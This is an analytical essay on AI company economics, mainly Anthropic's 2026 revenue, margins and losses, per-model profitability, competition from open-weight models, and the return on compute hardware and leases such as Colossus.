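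Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters, though growth in usage more than made up for it. Customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn. If Anthropic removes them, that money stays in the accounts as earned revenue but won't recur, so a run-rate that includes it overstates revenue for the coming year.

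### From adjusted profit to net loss

For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5bn, an operating loss of $567m and a net loss of $23.3bn. (Deutscher gives the operating loss as $536m, but the amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, gives $567m.) A few large items account for the differences between the three results.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.5bn |
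| Donation matching | −$2.0bn |
| Mostly pay in shares | −$1.1bn |
| **Operating loss** | **−$0.6bn** |
| Change in value of notes and similar contracts | −$21.9bn |
| Everything else, including interest and tax | −$0.8bn |
| **Net loss** | **−$23.3bn** |

The $1.1bn is the gap between the adjusted and reported results, minus the donation charge. The $0.8bn also comes from subtraction.

Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 that converts into ten shares worth $10 each. If the share price rises to $30, the company owes the investor $300 in shares and has to record a $200 loss. Mowshowitz argues that the notes have in effect already been converted, and these charges should stop once the notes formally become shares. The charges reflect a real loss to existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of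 the company, but they aren't a cost of running models.

Adjusted profit is too generous in a different way, because it excludes $1.1bn of shares given to employees. These shares are part of employees' pay, and without them Anthropic would probably have to offer higher salaries. They are therefore a real running cost, even though no cash leaves the company. It is more reasonable to exclude the $2.0bn that Anthropic recorded for matching its employees' charitable donations with shares, because that expense has little to do with selling AI, though it could recur if the programme continues.

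Adding back only the donation charge gives an operating profit of about $1.4bn, or 8% of revenue, the same as Anthropic's reported operating margin in the second quarter. On the company's adjusted measure, however, the margin fell from 19% to 15%, and Nolan attributes most of the fall to the expensive short-term compute. The 8% comparison is less reliable than the adjusted one because the second-quarter result may also include some charitable charges.

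"Adjusted" has no fixed meaning, so a company's adjusted figure can change. Before the amendment, Bloomberg reported an adjusted margin of 11% for the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. On revenue of about $17bn, the difference between 11% and 15% is roughly $0.7bn.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6bn of cash in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports, even though it made an operating loss of $1.3bn. The two figures differ partly because pay in shares and matched donations reduce profit without using cash. Interest of $2.4bn on its cash and investments also helped, and more than covered the operating loss, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. But that interest comes from money its investors put in, so it isn't evidence that selling tokens is profitable.

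### The invented company's accounts

The invented company's accounts are simpler because it has no notes or share-based pay. It splits its computing costs according to hours used and counts its $0.5bn of support, payment and partner fees as a cost of delivery.

| Step | Cost | Profit left from $5.0bn | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving all users | $3.0bn | $2.0bn | 40% |
| Support, payment and partner fees | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | 30% |
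| Research compute | $2.0bn | −$0.5bn | −10% |
| Other research and staff | $1.0bn | −$1.5bn | −30% |

The company's gross margin is 30% and its operating margin is minus 30%. If it published a single figure for compute costs, as Anthropic does, outsiders would see $5.0bn of compute against $5.0bn of revenue, a margin of zero. They could not tell that it has $2.0bn of revenue left each year after paying for the computing its users need.

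Splitting the fleet by peak capacity instead would lower the gross margin to 10% and leave the operating margin at minus 30%. But the operating margin counts all of this year's research as a cost of this year's sales. The company spends $3.0bn on research and its staff, twice its gross profit, and much of that work goes into models it hasn't started selling.

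## Whether a model earns back what it cost to develop

The invented company's operating loss comes from counting a year's research spending against the same year's sales. Comparing each model's sales with its own development cost can give a very different result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this comparison to argue that a developer can lose money even when all its models are profitable.

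### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Amodei argued on the Big Technology podcast that "every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," The Decoder reported. The Singju Post (2025) dates the interview to 30 July. A week later, he went through three years of figures with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

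In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach quotes an example in which a company trains a model for $100m in 2023 and earns $200m from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1bn on a successor, which earns $2bn in 2025. Also in 2025, it spends $10bn on the next model.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result | Lifetime profit of the model trained that year |
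|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn | $1bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn | $10bn, if it earns $20bn in 2026 |

The $20bn figure comes from extending Amodei's pattern by a year. Without that $20bn, the company has made a $1.1bn profit on two finished models and spent $10bn on a third that hasn't earned anything. If the third model brought in less than $8.9bn, the company would lose money on the three together. Each model costs ten times as much as the one before, so the newest accounts for 90% of the spending so far. The success of the earlier models is therefore weak evidence that the whole investment will pay off.

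The argument holds only if each model earns a large enough multiple of its development cost, each keeps selling for long enough to do so, and growth in spending eventually slows. Amodei said that growth could end because models become too large to scale up further, which would leave a very profitable business, or because they stop improving, in which case the company would have wasted its last big investment.

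### A test for a single model

The premises about revenue and time can be combined in one formula:

lifetime profit = lifetime revenue × gross margin − development cost

Inference costs can determine whether a model makes a profit, though Amodei left them out of his 2025 example and said they would not fundamentally change the picture. A model breaks even when its revenue equals its development cost divided by its gross margin, which is about three times the development cost at a 33% margin and 1.25 times at 80%. A model that cost $1bn to develop and brought in $2bn of revenue would break even at a 50% margin and lose about $0.3bn at the 33% reported for OpenAI in 2025.

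In February 2026 Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example that includes the cost of inference. In his example, a model costs $1bn to train, then brings in $4bn and costs $1bn to run. Its margin is 75% before training costs, and its lifetime profit after them is $2bn. Meanwhile the company spends $10bn on the successor, so it loses $7bn that year.

With these numbers, each dollar of development brings in $3 of gross profit a year later, so the company makes a profit once growth in its development spending slows to less than threefold a year. Amodei told Patel that the industry's compute was growing about threefold a year. If development spending grew at the same rate, a developer with these figures would just break even.

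Amodei expects growth to slow because compute can't keep tripling in an economy that, even with powerful AI, might grow by 10% to 20% a year. He also expects diminishing returns. If a company raised the share of its compute used for training from 50% to 70%, it would have 1.4 times as much training compute, but he thinks the model would improve only slightly.

He illustrates a more settled industry with a company that spends $100bn a year on compute, half of it on training. The other half goes to inference, which brings in $150bn of revenue, so the gross margin is 67% and the profit is $50bn. Ignoring costs other than compute, such a company makes a profit whenever training's share of its compute spending is smaller than its gross margin.

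### OpenAI's GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5, in a study they published in January 2026 and revised in March. They covered the four months from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they counted everything it sold in that period, including older models such as GPT-4o, and called this the "GPT-5 bundle".

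The table sets the study's estimates of revenue and running costs, which roughly cancel out, beside the cost of development.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn | Monthly sales growing from $1bn in July to $1.7bn in December |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4bn | Share of the year's inference cost, in proportion to revenue |
| Staff who run the models | $1bn | 40% of pay, most of it in shares |
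| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Offices, legal and administration | $0.2bn | 1.6 to 2 times the 2024 rate |
| Research and development, April to August | $5bn | About 35% of an estimated $15bn for the year |

The $15bn for the year consists of $8.3bn for research compute, $4.6bn for staff, about $1bn for data and $1bn for other computing and offices. To estimate GPT-5's share, Sevilla and colleagues counted the spending between the release of o3, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, in mid-April and the release of GPT-5. The bundle's gross profit was about $2bn, which was $3bn less than its development cost. At $0.5bn of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months of sales instead of four to earn back that cost.

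Even at a gross margin of 45%, the top of the study's 90% range, gross profit would be only $2.7bn. The $5bn research cost is less certain, and the study gives no range for it. Counting only from April understates what GPT-5 cost to develop, because the model also drew on earlier research. But the figure covers all of OpenAI's research over those months, including work on other products and later models.

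The 35% share also looks too high. Mid-April to early August is 31% of a year and is centred slightly before midyear, so its share of steadily rising spending should be below 31%. At the study's assumed growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, the share is about 29%, or $4.3bn. On the other hand, OpenAI's audited accounts show that it paid Microsoft $10.59bn for research in 2025, well above the study's figure of $8.3bn for research compute from all suppliers.

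A loss is still the most likely result. If OpenAI treated free use as marketing and counted only the inference cost of paying users, its margin would be 66%, but its gross profit of about $4.0bn would be slightly below the lower figure for development costs.

Sevilla and colleagues also checked whether including GPT-5.2 would change the result. With it included, OpenAI had earned about $4bn of gross profit from the models by the end of February 2026, and had spent over $7bn developing them. The researchers thought three more months of sales might close the gap, but at February's gross profit of $0.7bn a month, it would take just over four months.

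Epoch AI did not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and its research helps with the next one. (Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but says that neither reviewed the study.) Still, the bundle earned only about 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar of development. At that ratio, slower growth in spending would not make OpenAI profitable, because even if it held research at $5bn every four months, it would need two and a half times as much gross profit to cover it.

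### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for 2026 give the opposite result. If a third of its compute bill in each quarter went to serving customers, the other two-thirds came to about $2.3bn in the first quarter. Its other operating costs that quarter were $3.0bn, so counting both as development gives a total of about $5.3bn. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6bn and about $9.7bn left after paying for the compute that served customers, which was almost twice the first quarter's development cost.

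This test is rough. It leaves out customer support and the cloud companies' fees, and it covers a quarter in which revenue more than doubled. Anthropic may also have spent more than three months developing the models it was selling. But the margin for error is wide, so Amodei's argument probably holds for Anthropic in 2026, though it did not hold for OpenAI in 2025.

### How long a model keeps selling

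Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of how long a model earns revenue. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts*, concludes from the same disclosure that new models seem to be the key to the company's growth.

In a company growing this fast, recent models would bring in most of the revenue even if customers never abandoned the old ones, so their large share does not show that a model sells for only six months. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter was $4.7bn. If models released before March had kept selling at that rate, they would have made up 28% of the third quarter's $17.0bn.

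The older models' actual share was below 20%, or less than $3.4bn. Their sales therefore fell by more than 25% over two quarters, assuming that they brought in nearly all first-quarter revenue. The fall was smaller if models released in March had already earned a lot by the end of that month. Either way, older models were losing sales while the market for AI was growing quickly, so a developer can't count on a model selling at its early rate for a full year.

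A shorter earning period reduces profit by a larger proportion than revenue, because the development cost stays the same. The table applies the test to Amodei's two examples and to the invented company. The company's $3.0bn of research is counted as the cost of one model that brings in $5.0bn a year at a 30% gross margin.

| Earning period | Amodei, 2025: $1bn cost, $2bn a year, no inference cost | Amodei, 2026: $1bn cost, $4bn a year, 75% margin | Invented company |
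|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1.0bn | $2.0bn | −$1.5bn |
| 6 months | $0 | $0.5bn | −$2.25bn |
| 3 months | −$0.5bn | −$0.25bn | −$2.6bn |
| Break-even period | 6 months | 4 months | 24 months |

Halving the period from a year to six months removes all the profit in the 2025 example and three-quarters of it in the 2026 one. The table is also based on steady sales. If a model's sales were still rising when a replacement arrived, the lost months would have been those with the highest sales.

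### Competition from open-weight models

A developer can charge a high price while its model is clearly better than the alternatives. Open-weight models limit that period because many companies can host the same model and compete on price.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models trail proprietary ones by taking an open model's benchmark score and finding the first publicly available proprietary model to reach it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

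These gaps have not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found a clear trend in a different measure, the time open models took to match the first proprietary model of each of three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents). That time halved with each era. Both findings can be right if open developers are copying breakthroughs faster while the leading companies keep releasing better models.

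Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open models scored two or three points below leading closed models on a widely used index and cost 30% to 60% as much. DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro, $3.96 per million output tokens, is about 40% of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol in October, although the two models aren't equally capable.

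Suppose an equally good open model appears three months after the model in Amodei's 2026 example is released, and the developer has to match the open model's price to keep its customers. The developer earns $0.75bn of gross profit in the first three months. If it then cuts its price to 60% of the original and sells the same number of tokens, it earns another $1.05bn over the rest of the year, and the model still makes a lifetime profit of $0.8bn. If it has to cut the price to 30%, it earns only $0.15bn more, and the model loses $0.1bn.

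Model developers don't have to match the cheapest price immediately. PitchBook argues that half of a benchmark lead disappears within six to twelve months, but that switching costs last longer because businesses have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. That protects Anthropic more than it protects any one model, because customers can keep Claude Code and move to a newer Claude model, as most evidently did in 2026.

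Customers can move some of their work to a competitor. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, although summer may also have played a part. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in those three months, so its customers spent more overall even as it lost ground to rivals.

Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Each of those tokens may bring in far less money, but the volume shows that customers now use open models on a large scale.

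### Shared research, failed runs and repeat customers

Any figure for a single model's profit depends on which costs and sales are assigned to it. Research is the hardest cost to assign, because a method developed for one model often improves several later ones. Spreading the cost over more than one generation seems fairer, but each model's costs must then also include a share of earlier research.

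Spreading research costs across models makes little difference for GPT-5. Suppose each four months of research served the next two models equally. GPT-5 would then bear half of the $5bn spent during its own development period and half of the roughly $3.8bn that OpenAI would have spent in the previous four months, assuming the same 2.3-fold annual growth. Its development cost would be $4.4bn, still more than twice its gross profit.

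Calculating profit for each model separately can leave out the cost of failed training runs. If a company spends $1bn on each of three attempts and only one produces a model it can sell, a gross profit of $2bn leaves that model with a lifetime profit of $1bn after its own training cost. Across all three attempts, the company has lost $1bn. Amodei's examples give each model's training cost without mentioning failures, while Sevilla and colleagues include failures because they count all research spending. Their approach is better for judging whether a developer's research pays, though it is less informative about the cost of any particular model.

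Revenue is also hard to assign to a single model, because customers often move to the same company's next one. Suppose a company earns $10bn a year from its current model and spends $3bn developing a new one that raises annual revenue to $12bn, with a 60% margin before development costs. If all $12bn is credited to the new model, it makes a profit of $4.2bn in its first year. But if every customer would have stayed with the old model, the new one added only $2bn of revenue and lost $1.8bn. If half the old revenue would have gone to competitors, the new model added $7bn and made a profit of $1.2bn.

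The value of a new model depends on what customers would have done without it, which no accounts show. The GPT-5 study credits the bundle with every sale, including subscriptions that people would have kept anyway. Because this overstates what the bundle earned, the study's finding of a loss is more convincing, at least over the four months it covers.

### If development never stops

Patel raised the main objection with Amodei, saying that a company that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it would no longer have the best model. If so, development is a continuing cost of staying in business, and a developer's profit before that cost has little practical meaning.

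Anthropic seems to see its position similarly. Mowshowitz reports that in its prospectus, Anthropic describes using AI to speed up AI development as central to its plans and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Lorica argues that cutting research might raise Anthropic's margins temporarily but would give competitors an opening.

Amodei expects companies to continue developing models but eventually to spend about as much on each new one as on the last, so that research becomes a regular cost that their gross profit can cover. Patel replied that a company's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so developers would have to make progress forever to keep their profits.

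Amodei's answer was that only three or four companies will be able to afford to compete, as in cloud computing. He referred to Cournot competition, a textbook model in which a few companies each decide how much to produce and the price stays above cost. For equal companies selling the same product, the margin is:

margin = 1 ÷ (number of companies × price elasticity)

The price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With three companies and an elasticity of 1, the margin is 33%. A company that uses half its compute for training, as in Amodei's example, needs a higher margin. To earn more, the companies would need either customers who care less about price or models different enough that customers would not want to switch. Amodei expects models to remain different, since each is already better at some kinds of work. But he acknowledged that if AI could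 build new models by itself, the high cost of entering the market might no longer protect the existing companies.

For now, the evidence favours treating most development spending as a continuing cost. Anthropic's older models lost sales within months, and open models match the leaders' scores about three months later. But some of the spending is an investment in growth, because a company that only wanted to keep its present customers would probably not need to triple its compute every year. Nobody outside the developers can say how much of the spending goes towards growth.

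If the invented company stopped all research today, it would go from losing $1.5bn a year to earning a gross profit at a rate of $1.5bn a year. If its sales then halved every six months, and its costs fell with them, it would earn only about $1.1bn in total. If sales halved every three years instead, it would earn about $6.5bn.

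## Calculating the return on money spent on computing hardware

The invented company paid $15bn for its chips and buildings, but its margins include that money only as yearly depreciation. A margin therefore can't show whether the $15bn was a good investment. Whether it was depends on how long the hardware generates income and what investors could have earned elsewhere.

### Four measures of return

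The simplest measure needs only two figures, which developers sometimes publish even when they disclose little else:

revenue per compute dollar = revenue ÷ all compute spending in the same period

The hypothetical company collects $5.0bn in revenue a year and spends $5.0bn on compute, so it brings in $1.00 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. This ratio leaves out staff, marketing and all other costs. It also makes companies that own their chips look better than those that rent, because a renter's compute bill includes the owner's profit.

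Payback time is how long the hardware takes to earn back its price:

payback time = purchase price ÷ yearly cash profit

Payback time is how long a machine takes to earn back its price in cash profit, meaning profit before depreciation. It does not account for anything that happens afterwards, so two machines that each take three years have the same payback time even if one becomes useless a month later and the other runs for another five years.

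Return on invested capital brings in the life of the hardware by subtracting depreciation:

return on invested capital = yearly operating profit ÷ money invested

Analysts usually deduct tax first, but the invented company makes a loss and pays none. The measure covers a single year, which may not be typical, and does not account for how long investors wait for their money.

Net present value does take account of the wait. If *K* is the purchase price, *C* the cash profit in each year, *n* the number of years and *r* the yearly return available elsewhere at similar risk, then:

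net present value = C₁ ÷ (1 + r) + C₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + Cₙ ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ − K

If *r* is 10%, $1.10 received a year from now is worth $1.00 today. A positive result means the hardware earns more than *r*. This is the most complete of the four measures, but it requires a forecast of cash profit for every year of the hardware's life. For AI chips, that means guessing the price of tokens several years ahead.

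### The yearly capital charge

Outsiders usually have one year's accounts and no forecasts. They can still allow for the cost of capital by converting the purchase price into an equal yearly charge, *A*, that repays the price over *n* years and gives investors a return of *r* on whatever they are still owed. The payments must be worth *K* today:

K = A ÷ (1 + r) + A ÷ (1 + r)² + … + A ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

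Multiplying both sides by (1 + r) and then subtracting the original equation cancels nearly everything on the right:

r × K = A − A ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Solving for *A* gives the capital charge:

A = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If investors require a 10% return, the annual charge on $15bn of hardware is about $4.0bn over five years or $6.0bn over three. Depreciation alone would be $3.0bn or $5.0bn a year. The extra $1.0bn or so is the return investors require, which is not deducted as a cost in operating profit.

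A recent financing indicates realistic values for *r* and *n*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company that exists only to borrow $34.5bn, buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The largest group of lenders, who have a partial guarantee from the chip supplier Broadcom, receive 5.75% a year. Lenders with no guarantee, who are repaid last, receive 8.5%. Shareholders normally expect a higher return than lenders, so 10% is a reasonable round figure for a company that funds its hardware with both debt and equity.

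The rate affects the annual charge less than the assumed life of the hardware does. For $15bn of hardware with a five-year life, lowering the rate from 10% to 5.75% reduces the charge from $4.0bn to $3.5bn a year. Shortening the life to three years, with the rate still at 10%, adds more than $2bn a year to the $4.0bn.

### The invented company's return

The company spends $2.0bn a year on power and operations. Depreciating the $15bn over five years adds $3.0bn a year, which gives the $5.0bn annual compute cost used so far.

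Customers use 60% of the hardware, which accounts for $9bn of the purchase price. Their share of the yearly cost is $1.8bn for depreciation and $1.2bn for power and operations. Subtracting those costs and $0.5bn of fees from the $5.0bn of revenue leaves a profit of $1.5bn, a simple return of 17% on the $9bn. If the hardware lasts only three years, the customers' share of depreciation rises to $3.0bn, profit falls to $0.3bn and the return falls to 3%.

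| | Serving customers, 5 years | Serving customers, 3 years | Whole firm, 5 years | Whole firm, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $9bn | $9bn | $15bn | $15bn |
| Revenue per compute dollar | $1.67 | $1.19 | $1.00 | $0.71 |
| Payback time | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Simple return | 17% | 3% | −10% | −23% |
| Yearly profit after capital charge at 10% | $0.9bn | −$0.3bn | −$2.5bn | −$4.5bn |
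| Net present value at 10% | $3.5bn | −$0.8bn | −$9.3bn | −$11.3bn |

If the hardware lasts three years, serving customers makes a small accounting profit but is still a bad investment at a 10% discount rate. The hardware earns back its price after 2.7 years, which leaves only about three months to earn a return.

The whole-firm columns subtract all research and staff costs but include no revenue from future models, so they understate the return if the research pays off. All four columns assume that cash profit stays constant for the hardware's whole life, which is optimistic. If the cash profit from serving customers fell by 20% a year as the chips aged, the five-year net present value would drop from $3.5bn to about minus $0.2bn.

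### How long a chip stays useful

Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. Alphabet has used six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon shortened this period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the speed of AI development.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the cloud companies of overstating the useful lives of their computing hardware to raise their reported profits. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry argued that Nvidia releases new chips so often that the real economic life of a chip is two or three years, and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by about $176bn from 2026 to 2028.

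Burry's estimate of $176bn in understated depreciation is plausible if he is right about how long the hardware lasts. Cutting its assumed life from six years to three raises yearly depreciation from a sixth of the purchase price to a third, a difference of a sixth of the price each year. His total is about $59bn a year, which would require an average of roughly $350bn of hardware in use. The big cloud companies were planning to spend nearly $700bn in 2026 alone, though some of that was for buildings.

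Friedman, in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, estimated that depreciating $10bn of chips over three years instead of six changes profit by $1.8bn a year. Spreading the cost evenly over each period would give a slightly smaller difference of $1.7bn. At Alphabet, the three-year life would cut net profit by roughly 10%, according to Dubach (2025), in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*.

Ed Yardeni, who edits a market newsletter, called Burry's concern reasonable but sided with the cloud companies. Nvidia told analysts the same month that its A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still fully used. But Nvidia benefits if customers expect its chips to last, and a fully used chip can still earn very little. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said he didn't want to get "stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation", which suggests that at least one big buyer shared some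 of Burry's worry.

"Fraud" is too strong a word for assuming a long chip life, since companies publish the assumption and auditors review it. Assuming a longer life moves depreciation into later years without reducing the total, and a company that retires a chip early has to record the rest of its cost at once. But if the assumed life is too long, reported profits are too high in the meantime.

Rental prices in 2026 support the cloud companies, at least for chips they bought a few years ago. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so the oldest ones have already passed Burry's three years. EconoTimes reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in 2026, more than the $2 that Erdil and Alderson each assumed in 2025. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs the owner only about 11 cents an hour.

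The rental price could fall a long way before an H100 became too expensive to run, but an owner with a limited power supply might retire it sooner to make room for a better chip. A megawatt of H100s brings in about $17.6m a year if they are always rented out at $2.74 an hour each. New chips for the same megawatt would cost up to $34.5m on Epoch AI's figures, a capital charge of about $9.1m a year. Replacing the H100s early makes sense only if the new chips bring in at least $26.7m a year, about 50% more than the H100s do.

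H100 rents may be high mainly because new chips are scarce. In the SemiAnalysis tests, DeepSeek's R1 cost 86% less per token on the GB200 than on the H100, so if GB200s were plentiful, H100s would have to rent for far less than they do now to compete on cost. Burry was probably wrong about chips from 2022 and 2023. Whether he is also wrong about chips bought at the higher prices of 2026 depends on how long the shortage lasts.

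### What a renter pays for

A developer that rents its chips still faces this uncertainty, because the rent has to cover the owner's capital charge as well as the running costs.

Suppose the invented company rented the same hardware from an owner who wanted a 10% return over five years. The rent would be about $6.0bn a year, covering the $4.0bn capital charge and the $2.0bn of power and operations. The company would report no capex on chips, but its compute cost would rise by $1.0bn and its operating loss would grow from $1.5bn to $2.5bn. Its investors would not necessarily be worse off, because they would no longer have $15bn tied up in hardware.

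Return on invested capital means little for a company like Anthropic, because other companies had paid for most of the chips it used. Its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice what it had spent on property and equipment in the whole first half, which would be an extremely high return for a company that owned its data centres.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus

Colossus is a group of data centres near Memphis owned by SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Anthropic is renting computing capacity there for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's May prospectus, as reported in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Some reports, including one by TensorFeed, said the payment covers only Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 chips. That would make the rent $7.78 per chip-hour.

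SpaceX's final prospectus in June gave a larger number of chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, the $1.25bn covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at both Colossus and its newer neighbour, Colossus II. On that basis, the rent was about $5.27 per chip-hour:

$1.25bn ÷ (325,000 chips × 730 hours a month) = $5.27

This is almost double the 2026 price of an H100 and close to the $5.45 median posted price for the newest chips in November. Colossus 1 contains a mix of H100s, slightly newer H200s and GB200s, so Anthropic was paying roughly the price of new chips for a fleet that was partly old. The rent also gave Anthropic the use of several hundred megawatts of working hardware within weeks, a benefit that a price per chip does not capture.

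The $1.25bn figure is now out of date. Anthropic's October prospectus describes amended agreements under which it will pay SpaceX about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors give no chip count for the new terms, so the higher rent could reflect more chips, higher prices or both.

A tenant who can leave at short notice usually pays more because the owner might be left with empty buildings. As the lease stood in June, either company could end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months. But Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models. SpaceX seems to have wanted the freedom to take the chips back or raise the rent. Under the amended terms, neither company can give notice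 until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

The lease has changed SpaceX's results. Before the rent began, SpaceX's AI business had a quarterly operating loss of $2.469bn, according to The Deep Dive. The rent is $1.25bn a month, or $3.75bn a quarter. In October SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributed to the AI business.

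### A payback time of less than a month

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggested that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. Morningstar compared the rent from Anthropic with the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus II, which an early draft of the prospectus had put at $2.7m per megawatt.

The arithmetic works, but the $2.7m per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. Colossus 1 has about 300 megawatts for 220,000 chips, so 325,000 chips would need about 440 megawatts. At $2.7m per megawatt, that capacity would cost about $1.2bn, slightly less than a month's rent. This is only about $3,700 per chip, a small fraction of what Nvidia charges. Morningstar describes $2.7m as a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11m per megawatt. Epoch AI lists almost exactly that much debt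 per megawatt for five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic's use, and separate loans pay for the chips inside them.

Adding chips at Epoch AI's $34.5m per megawatt raises the cost of the 440 megawatts to about $16.5bn. SpaceX would then need about 13 months of rent to recover its spending, not counting the cost of power and staff. The true cost may be higher, because Epoch AI's figure is for Google's chips and Nvidia's could cost more.

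A payback time of just over a year would still be excellent. But under the June terms Anthropic could have left after about six months, having paid less than half of the $16.5bn, so SpaceX's return depended on Anthropic staying or on another customer paying a similar rent.

### Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar

Lorica reported that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025. That figure had risen to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

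| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Extra revenue per extra compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | $3.14 |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | $1.26 |

The fivefold rise to $2.08 is impressive because the compute spending includes training and other research. Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its research spending, so customer revenue covered a larger share of the total. Cheaper token serving alone does not explain the rise.

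A ratio above $1.00 does not make a company profitable, because it has other costs. The ratio needed to break even is:

break-even revenue per compute dollar = 1 ÷ (1 − other operating costs ÷ revenue)

In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than computing were 45% of revenue, so it needed about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing to avoid an operating loss. Without the $2.0bn charge for matching employees' donations, $1.50 would have been enough.

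The last column of the table shows the marginal return, which is the additional revenue per additional dollar of compute. Revenue per compute dollar is an average, so it can stay high long after the marginal return has fallen. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic spent an extra $4.3bn on compute and earned an extra $5.4bn in revenue. That is $1.26 for each added dollar, compared with $3.14 in the previous quarter.

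This comparison can't separate the effect of compute from other changes. Without the $600m of price cuts and discounts, the marginal figure would have been about $1.39, so the drop is too large for them alone to explain. Some of the added compute also went into research that may bring in revenue later.

### Compute at short notice

In the amended prospectus, Anthropic blamed the fall in revenue per compute dollar on its $5.0bn of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic's efficiency would have improved without this short-term compute. The company did not disclose how much more it paid.

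The table estimates what revenue per compute dollar would have been if Anthropic had bought the same capacity at long-term prices.

| Assumed premium for short-term compute | Cost at long-term prices | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0bn | $1.72 |
| 25% | $4.0bn | $1.91 |
| 50% | $3.3bn | $2.07 |
| 100% | $2.5bn | $2.30 |

A premium of about 50% would explain the whole fall from $2.08. The marginal return would also have been about $2.05 instead of $1.26, so the added capacity may have been nearly as productive as the old but more expensive. A 50% premium is plausible because Colossus cost almost twice as much per chip-hour as an H100, but that compares different chips, and Anthropic's long-term prices are unknown.

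SpaceX probably supplied much of the $5.0bn. It received about $5.03bn from its largest customer in the third quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Neither company's filing confirms this. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch instead connected the weaker margins with smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale. SpaceX is the better explanation because the amounts nearly match.

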